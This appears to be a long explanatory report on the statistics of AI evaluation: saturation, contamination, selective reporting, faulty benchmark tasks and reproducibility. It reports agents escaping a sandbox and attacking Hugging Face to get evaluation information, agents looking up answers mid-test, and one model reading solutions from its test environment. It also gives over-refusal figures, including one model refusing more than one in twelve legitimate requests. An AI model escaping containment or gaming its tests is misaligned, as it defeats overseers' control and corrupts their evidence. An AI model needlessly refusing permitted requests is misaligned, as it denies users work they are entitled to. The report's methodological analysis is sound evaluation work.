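information = a²P(1 − P).

In two-parameter item response theory, a question with discrimination a that a model gets right with probability P provides a²P(1 − P) of information about the model's position on the scale. This is 0.25a² at P = 0.5 and about 0.02a² at P = 0.98, roughly thirteen times lower. Two hundred questions that a model gets right 98 per cent of the time therefore measure its position about as precisely as 16 questions with the same a that it gets right half the time.

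With a = 1, a one-unit gain on the scale raises a score of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises a score of 98 per cent only to 99.3 per cent. On 200 questions, the second gain reduces the number of failures from four to one or two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Differences between models are harder to detect near the limit, even though the earlier formula gives a smaller standard error there. For 200 questions, the standard error falls from 3.5 points at a score of 50 per cent to 1.0 at 98 per cent, a factor of about 3.6. Over the same range, the score gap produced by a given difference between models shrinks by a factor of thirteen.

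A difference the test can't detect may still matter to patients. An increase from 98 to 99.3 per cent in safe answers would spare about 13 people in every 1,000 an unsafe answer.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, covering subjects such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and factual accuracy. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models seem able to reach. Their index compares the best score with the fifth-best:

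index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. If five medicines assistants each refuse 199 or 200 of the 200 harmful requests, the index is 0.93. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which they class as high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

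The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 independent questions and its top five models score between 88 and 90 per cent. The gap between first and fifth is about 4.5 true standard errors, so the test separates them easily, yet its saturation index is 0.82. When they used the real number of questions, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92, so it is more trustworthy than the count.

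The paper identifies a benchmark's age and size as the most consistent predictors of saturation. It found that 42.9 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant by itself. The result for size is partly true by definition, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

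Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, so they could have detected only a very large effect. Expert curation looks more promising, since expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

Models' scores can also cluster well below 100 per cent, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives scores of 80.9, 80.8 and 80.0 per cent for three leading models. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often fail have checks that reject correct solutions, so the practical ceiling may be well under 100 per cent. Their index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it uses only the gap between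 models.

### Capability tests that can no longer rule out danger

Developers use dangerous-capability tests mainly to rule out danger. A model that fails tasks easier than a real cyberattack probably can't carry out the attack. But a model may solve every practice puzzle and still fail against a defended network, so once models pass such a test, it no longer supports a firm conclusion about the danger.

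In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current cyber evaluations. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, the model succeeded on 93 per cent of single attempts, compared with 79 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 60 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts per puzzle, it solved every puzzle that Anthropic ran. Counting the best of 30 attempts makes a benchmark saturate sooner, since repeated attempts raise the score. Anthropic's claim about "all" of its cyber evaluations seems slightly too strong, since the model scored 66 per cent on one of them, CyberGym.

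Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research were also saturated. In one, the model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold and 190-fold with the standard one. A few tasks still had room for improvement, such as the harder part of a compiler-writing test, where the model passed 66 per cent of cases against a threshold of 90 per cent.

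With its tests largely saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

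This is much weaker evidence than the saturated tests once provided. Following up only the five worrying answers could lower their number but not raise it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also expected Anthropic to clarify that one respondent had never directly said that replacement was unlikely. Even if none of the 16 answers had been worrying, the upper 95 per cent bound would be about 17 per cent of similar staff, by the same calculation as for the 200 harmful requests.

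The problem continued with later models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's second risk report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction.

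New cyber tests have restored some of the information lost to saturation, though perhaps not for long. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on several of them, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. According to the newsletter thezvi, ExploitBench was essentially saturated by Mythos 5.2. On ExploitGym the model solved 341 of 869 tasks, but some of the rest are impossible, so it is closer to the test's ceiling than 39 per cent suggests.

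Replacing test scores with measurements of real work doesn't remove sampling error. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi quotes an estimate that progress in AI research was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic's threshold for stronger precautions was 2, and it judged that the model had not reached it. The point estimate is below the threshold, but a claim to have ruled something out needs the whole interval to be below it, and here the upper end isn't. (The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models.)

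METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve of the kind used in item response theory, with the time a human expert needs as the measure of a task's difficulty. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than those tasks, and METR has to extrapolate.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. METR gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol under different rules for scoring cheating, and two of them, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, are above that limit.

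Thin coverage was already a problem at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for leading models in 2025. If a model passes half of those tasks, its success rate in that range has a margin of error of about ±26 percentage points.

The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in them could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. In an account of the method's limitations, METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat firmer because the models' results are correlated. Paired questions give the medicines company the same advantage.

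### Safety tests that every model passes

A safety test that all models pass is hard to interpret. The scores look the same whether developers have solved the problem, the questions are too easy, or the models were trained to pass the test.

Anthropic's tests of single requests show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The original set has 6,000 handwritten prompts, some harmful and some legitimate but on sensitive subjects. Because recent models scored almost perfectly on it, Anthropic generated a harder set of 140,000 prompts, in which the harmful requests are less explicit and the legitimate ones have elaborate justifications or an academic setting. The harder set is only in English, so the fairest comparison is with the English results on the original set.

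| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: original | Harder | Legitimate requests refused: original | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The new harmful-request prompts were barely harder than the old ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the new ones. This is some evidence that the models recognise thinly disguised requests, but it is equally consistent with the disguises being too thin to make a difference. The results also don't show how the models behave over a longer conversation.

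The harder set was also so large that a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was statistically significant, but when Anthropic read the responses, it found no meaningful difference in safety. Adding prompts can always make smaller gaps detectable, including gaps too small to matter.

The legitimate requests were much more informative. On the original set, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 tied for the fewest refusals and Opus 4.6 had the most. On the harder set the order reversed, and Sonnet 4.5 refused more than one request in twelve. The original scores did not reveal this, so they were not proof that over-refusal was solved.

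According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a long justification as a possible trick, whereas Opus 4.6 focuses on the information the user wants. If so, the harder set measures suspicion of long justifications as well as over-refusal in general. Making a test harder can change what it measures, so a company that does this should check what the new questions have in common. The harder set also worked only for older models, because Opus 4.6 already scores 0.04 per cent on it, which leaves almost no room to show an improvement.

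A saturated safety test can still detect when models get clearly worse, and Anthropic keeps its original set for this purpose. This works best with many prompts. If the failure rate rose from 0.4 to 1 per cent, failures would rise from about 24 to 60 on 6,000 prompts, but only from about one to two on the medicines company's 200 questions.

### Adaptive tests and human experts

A question gives little information about a model that is almost certain to pass or fail it, so an adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. It starts with a rough estimate of the model's position θ, picks the question that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough. If all questions are equally discriminating, 30 questions that the model has a 50 per cent chance of passing give nearly twice as much information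 as 200 that it has a 98 per cent chance of passing.

To use this method, the medicines company would first have to estimate the difficulty of a large pool of questions by giving them to many assistants. The pool would also need to include questions that the best assistants often fail, because careful selection can't add information that the questions don't contain. The method also assumes that every model finds roughly the same questions harder than others. That assumption fails badly for Anthropic's legitimate requests, since adding a justification made them much harder for Sonnet 4.5 and possibly easier for Opus 4.6.

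An assistant's failure rate on an adaptive test is also almost useless for predicting what patients will experience, because a good adaptive test selects questions that each assistant fails about half the time. The company could use such a test to rank assistants, but it would still need its random sample to estimate how often one of them gives an unsafe answer.

Comparing a model's score with those of human experts makes it possible to interpret the score without reference to other models. Biology PhDs scored 14 per cent on part of a test of unusual biological knowledge, and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent on the test. But Anthropic says it is unclear how any score on this test relates to the ability to develop a weapon, so outscoring the experts doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

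In an uplift trial, testers measure whether people do better with the model's help. Anthropic asked experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus and counted critical errors, with a maximum of 18. Groups using Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 averaged 8.4, 5.6 and 6.6 errors. The trial is far from saturated, because Anthropic would regard the capability as a serious concern only below 1.8 errors. It lowered that threshold from 4.5 after consulting experts, and all three averages are above both. The groups had two, four and three days respectively, so the extra time may explain why the Opus 4.5 group did best.

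Such trials are also small. Another of Anthropic's biology trials had 20 participants, some with the model and some with only the internet. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the difference in their average scores would be a little under one standard deviation of the participants' scores. A trial this small can detect a large effect, such as the doubling of scores that Anthropic found, but it would probably miss a modest improvement from one model to the next.

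Human comparison is easier for the medicines company, because pharmacists can answer the same 200 questions without knowing which other answers came from the assistant. If the pharmacists give unsafe answers to 1 per cent of the questions and the assistant to 4 per cent, the assistant has room to improve, which a comparison with equally weak competitors would not show. If the pharmacists also fail on 4 per cent, the company should first reread those questions, since some may have no safe answer that two experts would agree on.

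## Contamination and tuning to the test

Suppose the medicines company publishes its 200 harmful requests online so that outsiders can check its results. A year later it tests a new assistant, which handles 196 of them safely, a failure rate of 2 per cent. The requests may have been in the assistant's training data, so the company can't assume that it would handle unfamiliar requests as safely.

### Four ways a score loses its meaning

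Language models learn from text that developers collect from the web, so a published test can end up in the training data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets so quickly that developers struggle to keep them out of training data.

Safety training can have a similar effect without using any test items. A developer whose model fails on some test requests may write more requests like them, add good answers and train the model on those. This is ordinary safety work and probably makes the model safer, but the improvement may be largest on requests that resemble the test. For example, the model might learn to refuse to help someone sedate a flatmate but still help someone sedate a colleague.

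A developer can also test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The published score then overstates the model's ability, even if the questions were new to every version and there was no contamination.

Agents with tools can look up answers during the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, found in its own logs that agents had searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking puzzles or looked up newer versions of the code in a programming task. It calls this solution contamination, to distinguish it from exploiting a flaw in the grader. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, apparently to get information about their own evaluation. Accounts differ on whether the agents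 reached an answer key or were targeting the scorer.

The direction of the error depends on what the test measures.

| Route | Effect on a propensity test | Effect on a dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | Model usually looks safer | Model looks more capable |
| Safety training on near copies | Model looks safer, but may refuse more legitimate requests | Little effect, unless the model starts declining the questions and looks less capable |
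| Best of many private runs | Model looks safer | Model looks less capable, if the developer wants to show low risk |
| Answers looked up during the test | Model looks safer if it finds the marking criteria | Model looks more capable |

One exception is a forum thread that pairs a harmful request with a full answer, which could teach a model the unsafe response and raise its failure rate.

### Looking for traces of exposure

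The oldest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Outsiders usually can't do this because developers keep their training data private. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that the search also misses reworded items. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. The search can also raise false alarms. For example, a question about medicines that quotes a product leaflet will match thousands of web pages unrelated to the test.

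A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test designers put in their files. Developers can then exclude any document that contains it from training data, and outsiders can ask a model to complete it. A model that succeeds was probably trained on a file containing the string, though not necessarily on the questions. Failure is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the questions, because people who paste a question into a forum rarely paste the canary too.

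Membership tests look for signs that a model has already seen a test item. A tester might hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in, or measure how predictable the exact wording is to the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more aggressive version used on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source software projects in which a model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went.

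All three models recalled details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original fix from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of its description and fix, including line numbers.

GPT-5 could see the answers, so it could have leaked them in its questions. OpenAI used a second model to check every case of strong contamination for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the audit shows that exposure happened but not how many points it added to any model's score.

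Membership tests may work even less well on harmful requests, because a model with safety training might decline to recite a poisoning request that appeared many times in its training data. When the training data is private, often nobody outside the developer knows whether it included the test, and Angulo and colleagues recommend reporting that this is unknown.

### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

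Testers can check for contamination without seeing the training data by writing new questions that resemble the old ones as closely as possible and comparing the scores. The best-known example is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match the school mathematics test GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored several points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little difference between the two tests.

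The medicines company could do the same. Suppose its pharmacists write 200 fresh harmful requests and the new assistant fails on 18, or 9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of the public ones. The gap is 7 points, with a standard error of

√(0.02 × 0.98/200 + 0.09 × 0.91/200) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.6 to 11.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

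Contamination is only one of the remaining explanations. The pharmacists had read the old requests and may have tried to write less obvious ones. If the new requests are subtler, an assistant that has seen neither set will also do worse on them.

The company can check whether the fresh requests are harder by testing an older assistant whose training ended before the public set appeared. If that assistant fails on 3 per cent of the public requests and 9 per cent of the fresh ones, difficulty accounts for about 6 points of the 7-point gap. The remaining point has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it is not evidence of contamination.

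If the older assistant fails on 9 per cent of both sets, the sets look equally difficult and the whole 7-point gap remains. But the comparison now involves four failure rates, each with its own sampling error, so the margin grows to about ± 7.1 points and the interval just reaches zero. Both assistants answer the same questions, so a paired analysis could narrow the interval somewhat. With 400 requests in each set, the margin would be about ± 5 points.

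The company wouldn't need the older assistant if it planned ahead. If the pharmacists write all 400 requests at the start and the company publishes a random half, the two halves differ in difficulty only by chance. A 7-point gap would then have its original margin of ± 4.4 points.

Studies of safety benchmarks have reported much larger gaps, but the test sets they compared differed in more than age. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, classifiers that block harmful requests before they reach an assistant. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0 per cent of 1,300 prompts from public datasets, but on only 33.8 per cent of 145 prompts written for the study.

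Some of the study's gaps in accuracy between public and new prompts come from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B flags few prompts, so it is right on nearly every harmless prompt and wrong on most harmful ones. Its accuracy falls from 51.1 per cent on the public prompts to 24.8 per cent on the new ones. The published totals imply that it caught about 22 per cent of the harmful public prompts and about 20 per cent of the harmful new ones, so the mix explains nearly all of the drop.

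The same calculation for Qwen3Guard still gives about 91 per cent against 30, so the mix doesn't explain its drop. A difference in difficulty might, because the public prompts openly ask for things like malware, whereas the new ones use professional language. In one, a user claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. A sensible guardrail might let that through, and the study would count it as an error. Young acknowledges that the data can't prove contamination.

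*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap for protectai-v2, a detector of attacks on language models. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was perfect on a test that overlapped with public data but zero on 200 unseen prompts, where it caught no harmful prompts. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the two tests may also contain different kinds of prompt, and a detector that learned to spot hidden instructions could easily miss a plainly worded harmful request. If anything, a change of task explains a score of zero more easily than memorisation does.

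These studies give good reason not to rely on a guardrail's published score, but they don't show how much of that score comes from contamination, because neither used matched twins.

### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose the medicines company trains ten versions of its assistant, all with a true failure rate of 4 per cent, and tests each one on 200 questions. If the results are independent, the best version will fail about 2 per cent of them on average. The company can truthfully publish that result and still understate the failure rate by about half.

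The best-documented dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes determine each model's rating. The site measures preference, not safety, but selection affects any noisy score in the same way. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private model versions there before releasing Llama 4. Developers could keep the weaker results private.

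*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best result. It submitted two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the ratings don't really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can still exploit this noise by publishing whichever copy gets the higher rating.

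The size of the effect is less certain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena responds that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in.

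Part of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is real, and only the part due to luck is bias. New votes gradually remove that bias, and LMArena planned to label some heavily pre-tested models' ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A fixed safety suite doesn't collect new evidence in this way, so the bias remains until someone tests the chosen version on new questions.

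Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden versions could have been tried without undermining a published lead. The number depends on how similar the versions are. If they all make the same mistakes, the developer gains nothing by picking the best score, but the more their mistakes differ, the more luck can raise that score. In the paper's illustrations, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

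They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. Of 394 leads that one model held over the next in the ranking, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming that nobody had tested hidden versions. This is less surprising given that, with 395 models on one scale, most neighbours will be very close. The third-placed model's lead was convincing if no hidden versions had been tested, but would no longer be if the developer had tried three or more versions.

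Similarity is also easy to measure wrongly. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across all the individual questions but only 0.46 for the combined score. The combined score gives its two benchmarks equal weight, so it is affected most by random variation in the smaller one, which supplied 9 per cent of the questions and 91 per cent of the score's variance. The same can happen in a safety suite that averages its categories. If individual questions are equally variable, a category with 20 questions adds ten times as much variance to the average as one with 200, which gives a developer more random variation to select from.

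### When the questions are faulty too

OpenAI also asked software engineers to examine 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in its February 2026 audit, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and flawed tasks are likely to be among the hardest. The audit found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500, and did not examine the other 362.

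The most common flaw was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the task description. In one case, a fix had to contain a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name. Contamination therefore helps most on the faulty tasks, and passing one is some evidence that a model has seen the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it identified roughly which release of the software had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

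OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents and a researcher put the share at 27.4 per cent, and a separate review by engineers put it at 34.1 per cent. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the share would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

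This time the problem was faulty tasks, not leaked ones. The best score on the benchmark had still reached 80.3 per cent, so if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these are easy to pass because their tests miss incomplete fixes. Others have unstated requirements that the model may have either guessed or memorized, and the score doesn't show which.

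OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026 to test whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, the programs that control assets on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such contracts, noted that most of the benchmark's 120 flaws come from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025. The training data of the best-performing models runs to the middle of 2025 or later, so it probably includes some of the contests' reports. OpenZeppelin inferred this from the dates and did not test the models' recall.

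EVMbench blocks web access during the test, which stops agents from looking up the reports. It also includes a canary string, which may help keep the benchmark out of future training data, but neither measure removes what a model has already learned.

OpenZeppelin then examined some of the newest items, from after August 2025, which models were least likely to have memorised. It concluded that at least four flaws labelled high severity could not be exploited. One supposed attack relies on a subtraction wrapping around when its result falls below zero, but the contract's programming language cancels the transaction when that happens. An agent that correctly ignores this attack loses marks. Contamination raises EVMbench scores, while errors like these lower the scores of careful agents, so the total score alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

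OpenZeppelin is developing its own AI security tools and has a commercial interest in the subject. But anyone with the right expertise can check its four objections against the code, because EVMbench is public.

### Private sets, rotation and generated questions

Outsiders can't check the items in a private test. If EVMbench's items had been secret, OpenZeppelin couldn't have found the invalid ones, and agents would have kept losing marks for correct answers. If the medicines company kept its test secret, no outside pharmacist could point out that one of its "harmful" requests is an ordinary question from a carer.

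Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination and argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one, direct exposure to the items. A model may still have been trained on the sources the items came from, on the outcomes of events it is asked to predict, or on questions with the same pattern, or it may find the answers during the test.

Whether training on a test's sources is a problem depends on what the test is used to show. If the company writes private dosing questions from public product leaflets, an assistant trained on the leaflets will do well, and it should, because the job requires that information. If the company uses published poisoning cases to test whether the assistant can reason about an unfamiliar combination of drugs, an assistant that has memorized the cases can pass without that reasoning.

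Testing a commercial model also makes private questions less private, because the evaluator normally sends them to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. An evaluator can ask the developer not to keep or train on the questions, but usually cannot verify that the developer complies.

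Rotation limits the damage by replacing some of the questions in each round. The company can then publish the questions it retires, which restores some outside checking. But rotation makes rounds harder to compare. If the failure rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the assistant may have got worse or the new questions may be harder. Keeping 50 questions from one round to the next would help, but at a 4 per cent failure rate the company would expect only two failures among them, too few to link the rounds reliably.

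If the company generated its questions, it could publish its method instead of a fixed list. Outsiders could then inspect the method, produce their own questions and repeat the test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used such a method to write tests on machine learning and finance. Three recent models were much worse at reconstructing parts of these questions than parts of three older benchmarks, which suggests that they hadn't memorised the new questions. Experts would still need to review whether the questions are good. Publishing the method also lets developers generate an unlimited number of near copies to train on.

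For that reason, Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing a set of changes in advance, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence, and reporting the score with and without them. The medicines company could replace the flatmate with a colleague and the sedative with another of the same type. If failures then rise sharply, the assistant has probably learned the test's wording better than its purpose.

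Few published scores come with this kind of information. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports, and judged that 5 per cent of 38 documents fully described their controls against direct exposure. None covered all five types. The coders often disagreed, with kappas between 0 and 0.35 on individual questions, so the 5 per cent figure is rough. Some of the kappas were low because both coders almost always found nothing to record.

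The medicines company can keep most of the benefits of secrecy without asking the public to trust it completely by publishing a random half of its questions and giving the other half to an independent group of pharmacists under a confidentiality agreement. AILuminate, a general safety benchmark, similarly has both public and hidden prompts. The pharmacists could check the hidden questions for errors and run them once, on the version the company has already chosen to release. The company should also state how many versions it tested before choosing, since this takes no extra work and outsiders cannot find it out for themselves.

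## Repeating a result and moving a suite to another setting

The medicines company reports that its assistant gives unsafe answers to 8 of the 200 legitimate questions, or 4 per cent. It sends the questions and a description of its method to a university, which tests the same assistant and counts 18 unsafe answers, or 9 per cent. After a week of emails, the two teams find the cause. The company's harness adds an instruction to ask for a child's weight before giving a dose, which the description left out.

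### Repeating, reproducing and confirming

The company repeats a run when it tests the same assistant again with its own harness and settings. If the count moves from 8 to 10, the difference comes from randomness in the answers or in the judge's verdicts. Another team reproduces the result when it follows the documentation and gets the same answer within the stated error. If its answer falls outside that error, as happened at the university, the documentation probably omits something. Confirming the finding means testing the same claim another way, for instance with a hospital's own questions and a different judge.

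If the company's judge doesn't flag answers that leave out advice to call an ambulance, the university will get the same low failure rate by using the same judge. The hospital's test might reveal the error, but it might also give a different rate because its questions are harder. The EU's Code of Practice calls for consistent results under the same conditions, which covers repeating and reproducing but not confirming.

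Published results can sometimes be reproduced well. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the scores that developers report on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, match independent runs. Epoch AI compares each published score with its own standardised runs, which it treats as a strong estimate of the model's true accuracy and of how much that accuracy varies.

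### Prompt wording and temperature

GPQA Diamond is simple to run, since the model needs only a question, four options and an instruction. But Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running it use four different instructions. One instruction is to think step by step, and another is only to give the letter of the answer. The programs' default temperatures range from 0 to 1. One program also uses different system messages (standing instructions that come before the user's question) for different models.

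Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on a 198-question test and got average scores from 74 to 80 per cent, a range of about 12 answers. It says that the differences were not statistically significant, and that scores varied about as much when it changed nothing. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents this range as an effect of configuration. The experiment suggests that prompt wording has at most a modest effect on this model's score on this test, and doesn't establish that it has any.

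Prompt wording can strongly affect the results of a safety test, because an instruction can change what a model is willing to do. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when the system message encouraged it. A refusal rate for either model therefore means little unless the evaluator also publishes the system message.

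The evidence on temperature is mixed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent harmful requests to models at up to four temperatures, from 0.4 to 1.3. They report that higher temperatures consistently led to more unsafe answers, but their published ranges for each model family give this only weak support. The DeepSeek model failed on 2.9 per cent of requests at its safest setting and 3.0 per cent at its least safe. Among the Claude models, the safest and least safe configurations both used a temperature of 1.0. In the other three families, the lowest and highest failure rates come from different models, which differ in more than temperature.

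Zhang and colleagues also used a simulation to decide how many answers to collect for each request. They simulated data in which a single trait determined how safely models answered, then checked how much of the variation a statistical analysis could trace to that trait. The analysis recovered 24 per cent with one answer per request, 73 per cent with ten, and more than 85 per cent with thirty. They chose ten. A team that collects only one answer per request may therefore miss a real pattern, even if it has thousands of requests.

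### Harnesses and test environments

Agent tests leave evaluators many more choices, because the scaffold also determines which tools the model has and how it uses them. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up a benchmark.

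*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports a much larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model has in view as it works.

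Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is the right one for comparing it with a competitor's model, because that model can be tested under the same conditions. The 99.9 per cent score is the better measure of what Astra can do at its best. In a test of dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the one that matters, since a determined attacker would choose the better harness. Astra's 99.9 per cent should not be compared with another model's score on the Standard harness.

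Epoch AI describes the same trade-off for coding agents. A standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, while a leading commercial product gives a better idea of what the best systems can do. If evaluators adjust the harness separately for each model, they risk tuning it to the test.

The interface that carries requests to the model can also change the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Both companies have an interest in people using their interfaces, but an evaluator can check these claims by running each test with both interfaces.

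Sometimes part of the test doesn't run. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with its infrastructure. If a model solves 334 of 477 tasks, or 70 per cent, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent, depending on the 23 missing tasks. That range is wider than many of the gaps between leading models.

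A faulty environment can also make the score far too high. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained the software's complete history, including later changes, and the model read the solutions there. Another team that used the same faulty environment would probably have reproduced the score.

### Providers and hardware

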